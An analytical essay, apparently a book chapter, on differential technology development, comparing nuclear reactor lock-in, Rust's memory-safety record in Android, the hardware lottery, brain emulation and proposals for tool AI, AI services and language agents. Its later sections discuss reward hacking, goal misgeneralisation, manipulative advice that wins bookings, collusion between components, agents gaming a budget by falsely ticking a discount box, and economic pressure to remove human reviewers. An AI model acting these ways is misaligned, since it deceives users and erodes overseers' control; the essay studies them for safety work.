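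But sodium burns in air, and a leak caused a serious fire at Japan's Monju reactor in 1995. Graphite was involved in the Windscale fire of 1957 and in the Chernobyl disaster. Light water has a safety advantage because the coolant is also the moderator, so the chain reaction dies down if the water boils away. The safety ranking therefore depends on which accident one worries about most. It also requires comparing a design that has run for many thousands of reactor-years with others that engineers know mainly from prototypes and drawings. Lock-in makes the question hard to settle because the designs that lost gain little operating experience.

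Light water reactors probably became dominant for reasons that had little to do with civilian safety, and at least one alternative might have turned out safer with the same investment. The claim that a reactor known to be safer was available in 1960 is much harder to support.

Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had helped to invent the light-water reactor, tried to change course. He came to worry about scaling the reactor up from a submarine to a large power station, which leaves far more heat to remove after a shutdown. From 1965 to 1969, his laboratory ran an experimental reactor with fuel dissolved in molten salt. Weinberg later recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. He lost his post in 1973. By then the commission favoured sodium-cooled reactors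 for the next generation, so molten salt had to compete with them as well as with light water.

After the light-water reactor became the dominant design, most of the safety gains came from improving it. Some newer light-water reactors can cool themselves for about three days using gravity and natural circulation. In the terms of differential technology development, the industry added safety technologies to its existing design and never adopted a substitute.

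### What a memory-safety bug is

C and C++, programming languages from the 1970s and 1980s, are software's counterpart to the light-water reactor. Operating systems, browsers and much else depend on them. They give the programmer direct control of the computer's memory, which makes them both fast and dangerous.

A program written in C might set aside room for a name of up to 20 characters and then receive 200. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the program writes the other 180 over whatever comes next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses those characters carefully can sometimes use it to make the computer run their own instructions. In another common bug, use after free, a program gives back a piece of memory but keeps using it after another part of the program has stored something else there. The security firm ThreatDown describes memory-safety bugs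 like these as usually more severe than other kinds and more likely to be exploited. They have been the largest source of security vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone operating system, since its first release, according to the *Memory safety* page of Android's documentation.

A memory-safe language rules out most of these mistakes. Java does so partly by running a background process that works out which memory the program no longer needs. That takes time and memory, which is why programmers seldom write the core of an operating system in Java. Rust, which Graydon Hoare began as a personal project in 2006 while working at Mozilla, does most of its checking before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) rejects code that might use the data after its owner has released it. The running program also checks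 that a position in a list exists before writing there. Rust code is usually about as fast as C++.

### The campaign for memory-safe languages

For years the usual remedy for memory-safety bugs was to tell programmers to be more careful and give them better tools for finding mistakes. In 2019 Microsoft reported that these bugs caused about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year, and its engineers began arguing publicly for a safer language. Google's Chrome team found a similar share among its serious bugs. The US National Security Agency urged organisations to switch to memory-safe languages in 2022, and the White House did the same in early 2024. That October the federal cybersecurity agency and the FBI asked software makers to publish a memory-safety plan by the start of 2026. None of these government requests was binding. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, objected that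 the National Security Agency had lumped it together with C and ignored decades of improvements.

Google started accepting Rust in Android in 2021, before the government got involved, so the agencies can't take credit for the best-documented success. Memory-safety bugs made up 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), written by one of Google's own engineers, put the share below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so an increase in other bugs doesn't by itself explain the smaller share.

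Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One bug is a tiny sample, and researchers have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if they have missed nine out of ten bugs, Rust's rate would still be 500 times lower.

The one bug also shows why Google was right to keep its older defences after adopting a safer language. Rust lets programmers mark code as "unsafe" when they need to do something that the compiler can't verify, and about 4 per cent of Android's Rust is in such blocks. The bug was a buffer overflow in unsafe code for handling images, and it could have let an attacker run code on a phone remotely (The Hacker News, 2025). Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs,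 would have blocked the attack anyway, because it leaves forbidden zones around large blocks of memory and a program that tries to use one crashes.

Its engineers also gave up less than they expected. Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and developers rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, which makes the comparison fairer, but nobody assigned the languages at random, so teams may have picked Rust for tidier projects. Even with a generous allowance for that, the engineers seem to have given up little by using the safer language, and may even have gained.

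### Why the software campaign succeeded

Advocates of Rust could count the vulnerabilities they wanted to prevent, because every serious vulnerability gets a public record and an engineer can usually tell whether a memory error caused it. A sceptical manager could see the number fall within a few years. Reactor meltdowns are too rare to track this way, and the industry had already chosen its design by the time one happened. AI falls between these cases, because developers can count how often an agent makes a payment without permission, but not how often it would cause a catastrophe.

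Rust was also a good substitute. Operating-system programmers had mostly rejected earlier safe languages because using them meant giving up speed or control. Rust lets them keep both. Its difficulty is a real drawback, but programmers only have to learn it once.

Google's most important decision may have been to leave Android's old code alone. Rewriting all of it would have been very expensive. But bugs are concentrated in recent code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. If programmers stop adding new memory bugs, the total falls even while millions of lines of C++ stay in place. Google therefore focused on new code, and by 2025 its own developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android. Google could switch gradually because Rust and C++ can run inside the same program, whereas a utility can't replace part of a light-water reactor with a gas-cooled one.

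Google's position also helped because it could make decisions for much of Android on its own and pay for the training. This resembled the role of the US Navy, a single large customer that gave one design the early experience it needed.

### Whether chips decide which AI designs win

AI, too, may already be locked in by its hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

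Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the methods they needed by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the huge numbers of simple multiplications that neural networks require. In the 2000s, researchers began to use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games, which do many such calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same job with two cores and four GPUs.

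Chip designers have since tailored their products to neural networks, which makes unusual AI designs harder to try. Hooker describes how two Google researchers struggled in 2019 with capsule networks, which were meant to improve the recognition of rotated objects. These ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. By an estimate she cites, a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it pays off only if people keep using it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore build for designs that have already succeeded, which is another example of Arthur's increasing returns.

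The transformer suits these chips very well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that this made it cheap and convenient to develop, and that its dominance, which can now look inevitable, is partly due to infrastructure. The paper adds that this doesn't prove the alternatives were better. Hooker also acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that the lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on what works now, but raises concerns about neglected designs such as text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly.

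*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too. It recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which also gives manufacturers a market for those chips. This plan is reasonable for a large laboratory that designs its own chips, but it would be slow for anyone else.

Researchers can also change their designs to fit the chips. State-space models, an alternative to the transformer, keep a compact running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. In 2024 Tri Dao and Albert Gu reworked theirs to rely more on matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. *The Hyperscale Lottery* (2026) argues that such changes have made state-space models less efficient on small devices.

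Hardware matters much more to somebody promoting a safer AI system if the design needs a new kind of network than if its safety comes from how engineers combine existing models. Clerk, the booking program with separate components, could run on the same chips as Concierge. But those chips can also run a transformer that repeats its layers and reasons without writing anything down, so they give no particular advantage to the design whose reasoning people can read.

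## The early debate over brain emulation and synthetic AI

Clerk and Concierge both use language models that engineers trained. In 2014, before anything like today's language models existed, people who applied differential technology development to AI were weighing the more basic question of whether it would be safer to design a machine mind or copy a human one. Bostrom's 2002 paper had touched on this in its remarks about uploading. He gave it several pages in his later book, where he found the case for promoting brain emulation weaker than it first looks.

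### Three routes to a machine mind

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain that works the way the brain does, down to some chosen level of detail. The usual plan has three steps:

1. **Scan.** Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice through an electron microscope. This destroys the brain.
2. **Translate.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses where neurons connect, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. Researchers must also work out how each neuron responds to signals, using recordings from living brains or clues in the cell's structure and chemistry.
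3. **Simulate.** A computer runs the model, ideally connected to a simulated body that supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only has to match the original's outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary could write convincingly in her style, but if asked about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. A faithful emulation would remember the holiday if she did, because it would reproduce the processes in her brain that hold the memory.

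Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, borrows features of the brain without copying a particular person's brain. For example, engineers might imitate the wiring of a patch of cortex and train the result to do office work. Synthetic AI is designed without copying a brain. The boundary between the two is blurry, since artificial neural networks began as a crude imitation of nerve cells.

### Why a copied person might be safer

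Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considered three possible advantages of emulation and had doubts about all of them.

People have long experience of what human minds can and can't do, so an emulation's abilities should be easier to predict than those of an unfamiliar AI. However, that experience is limited to unmodified human minds. Nobody knows how a human mind would respond to having its memory enlarged or its speed multiplied, and careful engineers might be able to design an AI whose responses to such changes were easier to predict.

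An emulation might also inherit human motives, which would avoid the problem Byrnes raised against LeCun of how to specify a goal. But the copy might need to be extremely accurate to preserve someone's values, more accurate than it needs to be to do useful work. And even a perfect copy of a decent person might behave badly if given the chance to dominate the world.

The remaining hope was that emulations would lead to a slower takeoff, the rise from human-level to far greater intelligence, giving people time to correct mistakes. Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect this. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that emulation could even make the takeoff faster, because progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt.

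### How a push for emulation could produce something else

Funding brain emulation might make the world more dangerous even if emulation is the safest route. Bostrom's reason is technology coupling, in which developing one technology leads to another. This can happen because the first is a necessary step towards the second, or because the second is an obvious thing to do next. Researchers working towards emulation would gather a lot of data about the brain and build working models of parts of the cortex. An AI company could use those models long before anyone had emulated a whole brain.

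Bostrom expected the resulting brain-inspired AI to be, on average, more dangerous than either emulation or synthetic AI. Its engineers could assemble copied parts without understanding how the whole worked, and unlike an emulation, it wouldn't have human motives by default. A funder who aimed for emulation, the safest of the three, might therefore end up with the most dangerous, and would have done better to let synthetic AI arrive first.

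Bostrom acknowledged that the strength of the coupling was disputed. In principle, emulation requires only modeling small parts of the brain accurately and connecting them correctly, not understanding thought. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who promotes emulation, discussed the question with Sandberg, and that they concluded the work might not help AI research very much. It explains that copying a brain doesn't have to depend on learning its algorithms.

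Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, was less sure. She listed computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the inputs to emulation. All three would also speed up brain-like AI, so the case for advancing any of them depends on which technology it helps more. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared the safety of the same three routes and singled out the importance of nanoscale neural probes, tiny devices for measuring activity in the brain. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's ranking would want to fund tools that are necessary for emulation but not for brain-inspired AI.

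Some later advocates reject the ranking. *Biological superintelligence*, a forum post, proposes brain-like minds as a solution to AI safety, and includes coarse brain simulations and neuromorphic AI as well as emulations and brain implants. On that view, falling short of full emulation would still be a kind of success. The disagreement is over whether an AI that roughly resembles the brain would also have human values. Bostrom's doubts seem well founded, because a designer could copy the parts of the brain that make people clever without copying whatever makes them kind.

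### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom also thought that mature synthetic AI would be more powerful than any emulation, so somebody would probably still build it even if emulations came first. The world would then face two dangerous transitions, when it might have faced only one if AI had come first.

Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, *e* the risk from introducing emulations, and *b* the risk from later developing AI in a world that already has emulations. The emulation route has a total risk of *e* + (1 − *e*) × *b*, and it is safer only if this total is less than *a*.

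Suppose, for illustration, that *e* is 10 per cent. To break even, emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. The required reduction is smaller when the initial risk is higher, which is why Bostrom found the emulation route attractive only to somebody quite pessimistic about people's ability to manage AI without help.

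The help could be substantial, because emulations could run faster than biological brains and in large numbers, which would narrow the gap between AI and those trying to control it. In Bostrom's example, a project with a six-month lead over its rivals runs its emulations at 100,000 times human speed, which gives them 50,000 years of working time to study AI safety before any competitor catches up. Salamon adds that a team could save a copy of a mind at its most productive and restart it from there, or test the same person repeatedly before trusting them with a job. The copy might well be a person, and she recognises that moral objections might rule this out.

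Technology coupling makes the calculation even less favourable to emulation. In the pessimistic case, AI carries a 50 per cent risk. If emulations would reduce that to 30 per cent, the emulation route has a total risk of 37 per cent. If brain-inspired AI carries a 60 per cent risk, and a push for emulation always leads to either real emulations or brain-inspired AI, the push is worthwhile only if it produces real emulations more than about 43 per cent of the time.

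Bostrom was fairly confident that the transition to AI would be less dangerous if emulation came first. But when he included the risk of the earlier transition to emulation, he found the overall comparison "very unclear". He thought promoting emulation would appeal most to someone who thinks people are very unlikely to learn to control AI in time, is not too worried about brain-inspired AI or the second transition, expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default, and wants superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late. According to the reading-group post, reasoning with this many detailed steps may be brittle.

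Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asked instead how to make emulation less risky. They concluded that it would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would still be slower, making its effects more gradual. They were less sure about a second suggestion, that researchers should scan brains before fully understanding them, so that more emulations would exist at the start. Much depended on computer security. If thieves can easily take over other people's processors, emulations could destabilise relations between states. Open research looks safer if owners can protect their machines, and Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommended it.

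Their advice conflicts with Bostrom's concerns in two ways. Earlier emulation leaves less time to prepare for the AI that follows, and open research gives AI companies free access to every partial result.

### Language models arrived first

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that emulation was at least fifteen or twenty years away, and that its many laborious steps would give people plenty of warning. So far he has been right, but synthetic AI has advanced faster. Saad (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, describes deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as the dominant approach to AI and progress on detailed human emulation as modest by comparison. He thinks such emulations may not be feasible for decades.

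Language models also fit awkwardly into Bostrom's scheme. They are synthetic, because they weren't made by copying a brain. But he considered synthetic AI safer than brain-inspired AI partly because building something from the ground up usually requires understanding it. Training lets developers build language models with much less understanding, so the leading synthetic design has one of the main faults he expected in brain-inspired AI.

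Brain mapping has since advanced a long way, mostly in small animals. The table shows its state as Zanichelli and colleagues described it in September 2025, with rounded neuron counts.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in several individuals | Crawling and simple responses to surroundings |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete brains, male and female | Neural responses and circuits involved in feeding and grooming |
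| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Control of eye position, and swimming in response to visual motion |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex, with connections largely inferred |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain | Activity in simplified networks approaching human scale, as tests of computing power |

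The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of its neurons. The largest computer simulations approach the human brain in size, but they don't copy the wiring of any particular person's brain.

A complete wiring diagram of a nervous system is still far from a working copy. Researchers published the first map of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986, after 15 years of work. OpenWorm, a community project to simulate the whole animal, started in 2011. Its simulated worm can crawl, but the nervous system sends commands to the body without receiving sensory feedback. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm adds basic sensing and moves in a realistic zigzag. OpenWorm's developers have not yet reproduced real worms' ability to learn, for example to avoid smells they associate with harm.

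Emulating a brain from its wiring is difficult because the wiring leaves out much of how neurons communicate. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons in living worms and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Recordings of neural activity could supply the missing information, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. The closest attempts recorded about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm.

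Cost is another obstacle, although it has fallen sharply. Mapping and checking one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original worm and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Much of the saving came from AI that traces neurons automatically. The clearest link between the two fields so far is that progress in AI has sped up brain mapping, the reverse of the effect Bostrom feared.

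### What partial progress is worth

His fear could still have been right. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post written after the 2025 report, accepts that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. It argues that an emulation project that solved anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would give AI companies powerful new methods without producing a human mind that could help. The post says that a company called Flourish has $500 million in funding and hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

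Koene and Sandberg would presumably reply that researchers can copy a brain without understanding it, but current plans make this harder to believe. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. They therefore want researchers to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply those rules to larger brains. Some of that knowledge might be useless to an AI company, since knowing how one cell fires is different from knowing how a brain learns. But the forum post also warns against filling the remaining gaps with machine learning, because training a model until it performs well can make it more capable without making it more human. This seems to be the strongest point against emulation as a safety strategy, since the hope that an emulation would be safe depends on how accurately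 it copies the brain.

Emulation has never been promoted hard. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, fewer than a single leading AI laboratory employs. Nobody knows how far a large programme would have got if it had started in 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom published their technical roadmap.

The case shows how much the value of promoting a design depends on timing. Suppose that doubling the field today would add a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that emulation arrives before very advanced AI, and that emulation arriving first would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points. Doubling the field would then reduce the risk by a hundredth of a point, and even a tiny contribution to dangerous AI would cancel that gain. If governments held AI back for decades, the two technologies might again be close enough in time for extra funding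 to matter. Bostrom similarly wrote in 2014 that speeding up emulation would make a difference mainly if machine intelligence came late.

Supporters can also look for parts of the work that would be useful even if nobody ever finished an emulation. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* argues that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature in ways that help alignment, but acknowledges that researchers don't agree on the best path or the likely cost. Byrnes argued in 2023 that mapping the brain's connections looked good from the standpoint of AI risk. The forum post otherwise opposes emulation research, but it gives Byrnes's argument some credence for mapping that doesn't try to work out how the brain learns.

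## Tools, services and language model agents as alternatives to a single autonomous agent

Emulation, brain-inspired AI and synthetic AI differ in where a machine mind comes from. Other proposals for safer AI focus on how much a system should do on its own. Concierge holds its user's card and acts alone, while Clerk splits the job among parts that can each do little. Between 2012 and 2023, people worried about AI suggested several designs closer to Clerk: a tool that advises but never acts, a large collection of separate services, and an agent that thinks in text. By 2026 the leading laboratories were selling agents that think in text, but had trained them in a way that weakened the argument for their safety.

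### A tool that only shows its answer

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected somebody to build an AI far more capable than people, and wanted to work out in advance how to give it an acceptable goal. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that switching on such an AI would end in disaster, even if a hundred outstanding experts had checked its goal, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

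Karnofsky preferred an AI that doesn't pursue a goal in the world. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If the driver dislikes it, she can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick her. An agent program calculates which action would score highest, given its data, and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but displays the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. This separation was possible in nearly all software of the time, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

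He also answered the objection that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone that reckless would ignore the institute's safety theory as well, so the remedy is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This reply concedes a good deal, because if a tool is an agent with the last step missing, publishing the safer design won't keep anyone from adding that step.

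Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, accepted that a planner that only makes suggestions might turn out to be the best design, but argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that it would need much the same safety work as an agent. Google Maps doesn't compare every possible route, and on harder problems a planner has to settle for a good answer that its search happens to find. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdid people at such problems would have to invent methods and write its own code, which would make it much stranger than a route finder.

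Explaining the answer is difficult too. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for it was a tree of billions of positions. If engineers respond by rewarding the planner for explanations that people believe and that prove accurate, it may find forecasts that come true because people believe them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts certain, imminent death, and the patient believes it, gives up on life and dies, which ends the disease at no cost.

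These arguments mean that a tool offers less benefit, but still some. A bad plan does no damage until somebody carries it out, and a suspicious user can ask for a second opinion. But this protection depends on the user's judgement, which is weakest where she most needs help, because she can't easily check a plan she could never have made.

A tool may also advise its user to let it act on its own. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, points out that a good planner considers every resource its user has, including the planner itself. If someone asks Clerk for the cheapest way to handle a year of business trips, it might sensibly suggest that she give it her card so that it can book them itself.

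### Whether agents outcompete tools

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were mostly arguing about safety. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues instead that agents will outcompete tools, whether or not tools are safer, because agents get more done and learn better.

The economic half of the argument starts from the delay added by the person who approves each action. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a human trader accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program only doubles the speed. The table applies this to an invented office job as the software improves but the reviewer stays the same speed.

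| Time the software takes | Time the reviewer takes | Total | How many times faster without the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 65 minutes | 1.1 |
| 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.8 |
| 36 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes 36 seconds | 9.3 |

The reviewer's cost rises from almost nothing in the first row to an extremely high level in the last, so a firm that sincerely wants to keep people in charge may find two product generations later that it can't afford to.

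A human reviewer who catches mistakes might be worth the wait, but Gwern expects this benefit to fade. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People who rarely make decisions also lose the skill, as happens to drivers who follow their satnav.

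Chess may not be a good guide to every decision, because a chess program has a clear score to aim for and nobody minds who authorised the move. When a traveller chooses between a dawn flight and a long stopover, her choice settles what the right answer is, so removing her doesn't make the result more accurate. Other decisions, such as whether to close a factory, are slow for reasons unrelated to computing, so five minutes of human attention adds little delay. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. The economic argument for agents therefore seems fairly weak for rare decisions with high stakes but strong for fast, repetitive work with measurable results, which is unfortunately closer to what most work is like.

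The second half of the argument is that a system needs far fewer examples to learn from when it can choose them itself. Suppose a program has to find, to the nearest pound, the highest fare a customer will accept, somewhere between £1 and £1,000. If it sees her answers to randomly chosen fares, it may need about a thousand of them. If it can choose each fare, it can start with £500, try £250 or £750 depending on her answer, and finish in ten questions. Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of AI, from choosing which parts of an input deserve attention to choosing training data, network designs and experiments. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned first by predicting moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

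He also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to only communicate, as a tool does, so it should match any tool and beat it wherever acting helps. He explicitly assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, but whether it has is most of what a safety researcher would worry about.

However, "action" covers very different things here. Every transformer selects which earlier words to attend to, but that has no direct effect outside the model, such as charging someone's card. AlphaGo acted only on a simulated board. A laboratory could use all of Gwern's methods to train the model inside Clerk and still leave the payment to someone else. The learning argument does establish that developers will want to train on the results of actions, and such training can produce habits that the finished product keeps even if it has no power to act. For example,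 a booking model that learned by trial and error to get fares accepted might describe them very persuasively.

Language models acquired most of their general knowledge from a fixed body of text, with no opportunity to act, which goes against the essay's view that a tool soon gets stuck on its existing data. But people wrote that text in pursuit of their own aims, and a model that predicts it well can imitate them. Gwern had thought the danger of a planning tool behaving like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate people in this way.

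### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed thinking about AI in terms of what it does for people. He thought the debate had started in the wrong place, by imagining a single artificial mind and then asking whether to let it act. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a bounded task, and together they can do anything a general AI could. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection keeps growing without any part of it having to rewrite itself.

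His simplest example is translation. A superb translator would need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but each job ends once the text is translated. The system gains nothing by acquiring money or avoiding shutdown, and trying to do either would slow its translation, so developers selecting for efficiency would tend to remove that behavior.

Larger jobs need several systems. If a town wants a footbridge, Drexler's scheme for engineering design would run roughly as follows:

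1. A conversational system discusses the bridge with the council and turns their wishes into a rough concept.
2. Another system translates the concept into technical requirements.
3. A generator proposes designs, simulators score them against the requirements, and the cycle repeats.
4. Separate systems screen the best designs for faults and compare them with rivals.
5. The council chooses, builders build, and developers use what they learn from the finished bridge to improve the next version of the software.

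Nothing in the list has the task of improving itself or of steering the world towards some state. Developers can test each component alone before anyone relies on it. They can also have some systems propose plans and reward others for finding faults in those plans. A component that is a fixed function and keeps no memory between jobs has little chance to collude with the component that checks it.

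Drexler presented the AI services model both as a description of how companies already developed AI and as advice to continue. He explicitly linked it to differential technology development. A safer path that follows the industry's existing direction has a very low safety tax, and its supporters don't have to persuade anyone to slow down.

Drexler had an answer to the worry about manipulative advice raised by Yudkowsky's example. Suppose a flight is worth £100 to a traveller. If the adviser describes it plainly, she books it half the time, and if it falsely claims that only one seat is left, she books 90 per cent of the time. Training that scores the adviser by the results of its advice gives the plain description an average of £50 and the lie £90. If training instead scores the adviser by the flight's value assuming she takes the advice, both versions get £100, so the lie has no advantage.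 This solves the problem in the example, but a company that depends on bookings would have to choose the second score even though the first would bring it more bookings. Drexler conceded that competition may favour appealing messages over good ones.

On competition more broadly, he distinguished fast decisions from strategic ones. Machines will steer missiles and trade shares because people are too slow. A strategy can take years to write and still include an immediate response, as American nuclear plans do. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options, and a person in a hurry could choose one in seconds. He therefore saw little reason for leaders to give up control.

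This seems right for presidents and nuclear plans but is less convincing for ordinary firms, where strategy is often the sum of many small choices. A travel manager who approves a 10 per cent cut in costs has made the strategic decision, but the software's choice of ten thousand flights then determines which hotels close and which staff spend the night on a bus.

Drexler acknowledged that dangers would remain. There is no sharp boundary between a set of services and an agent, and interacting services could unintentionally start to behave like one. Some customers will want open-ended results, such as making as much money as possible, which bounded tasks do not fully provide. Comprehensive services would also make it easier to build a dangerous agent, and he expected somebody to do so unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that by then people would already have very capable systems for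 advice and security. This argument works only if defenders have installed those systems before the agent appears.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, written after several conversations with Drexler, Ngo (2019) considered the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions. One reason for scepticism is that a general system may be cheaper than hundreds of specialised systems. Drexler had argued that packing every ability into a single agent would only hide the complexity. Language models later became able to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions with the same network. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialised systems and that this development seriously weakened his argument about complexity, though he thought his broader model still fitted.

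### The 2023 case for language model agents

In the spring of 2023, programmers began running GPT-4 in simple loops and giving it goals. AutoGPT, the best known of these projects, often got stuck. Around the same time, researchers at Stanford and Google filled a simulated town with 25 characters, each run by a language model that kept its memories and plans as written notes. When they gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, the characters spread the invitations and several attended.

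In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents ease three familiar problems. First, engineers who train an agent by reward often reward the wrong thing. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding points, and the boat went round in circles hitting targets without finishing the race. Second, an agent can learn the wrong goal even with a sensible reward. One program that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a game level kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. Third, it is hard to tell what goal a network has from its internal numbers.

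A person gives a language agent its goal as a sentence, such as "find a flight to Lisbon under £500". The model can already interpret this roughly as people mean it, including the unstated condition that it shouldn't commit fraud. The agent's plan is a text file, which a person can read and correct before the agent acts on it.

Paul Christiano reached a related view when considering whether the Alignment Research Center, which he ran, should publish its evaluation team's findings on what language model agents could do. Publishing might help others build better agents. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that it was still worthwhile, partly because speeding up these agents seemed neutral for safety or perhaps good. In his view, the main risk of AI takeover comes from scaling up systems that developers optimise as black boxes. A system that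 gets more of its ability from steps people can understand, joined by readable text, depends less on that scaling.

Christiano's other reason was timing. Few people had yet put much work into agents, so the easy improvements had not been made. If language models kept improving in the meantime, a later rush of investment could produce a sudden jump in what agents can do. Working on agents early would use up the easy improvements while the models were still weak, and give people more time to study the problems. He acknowledged that better agents would also attract money to AI in general and shorten the time available to prepare. He guessed that the net effect was positive, but he discouraged people from speeding up agents as a safety strategy.

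The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that a language model that only suggests plans is harmless until an agent can use it, at which point it could quickly make that agent more capable. Since researchers will build agents anyway, the post considers speeding up work on agents as much as possible and slowing work on tool-like planners. This reverses Karnofsky's advice, and the case doesn't seem strong enough to act on.

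The case for speeding up agent development depends on early agents being weak enough to study safely, and on people making good use of the warning they provide.

The arguments for language agents assume that the reasoning an agent writes down is what determines its actions. If the model instead forms a plan internally and then writes something plausible, the reader learns little. The text also has to be short enough for people to read. If an agent writes 300 pages a day, people would need another AI to go through them.

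The more fragile assumption is that the language model gets no further training as part of the agent. AutoGPT's programmers took a finished language model and ran it in a loop. A company that wants a better booking agent can instead train the whole system end to end, using reinforcement learning that rewards only completed bookings within budget. This pushes every step the agent writes towards whatever makes success more likely. Training preserves clear and honest explanations only if they help, and it also reinforces ticking the residents' discount box, because that helps the agent stay within budget. The reward problem that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to avoid then comes back, even though the agent's goal is still written in plain English.

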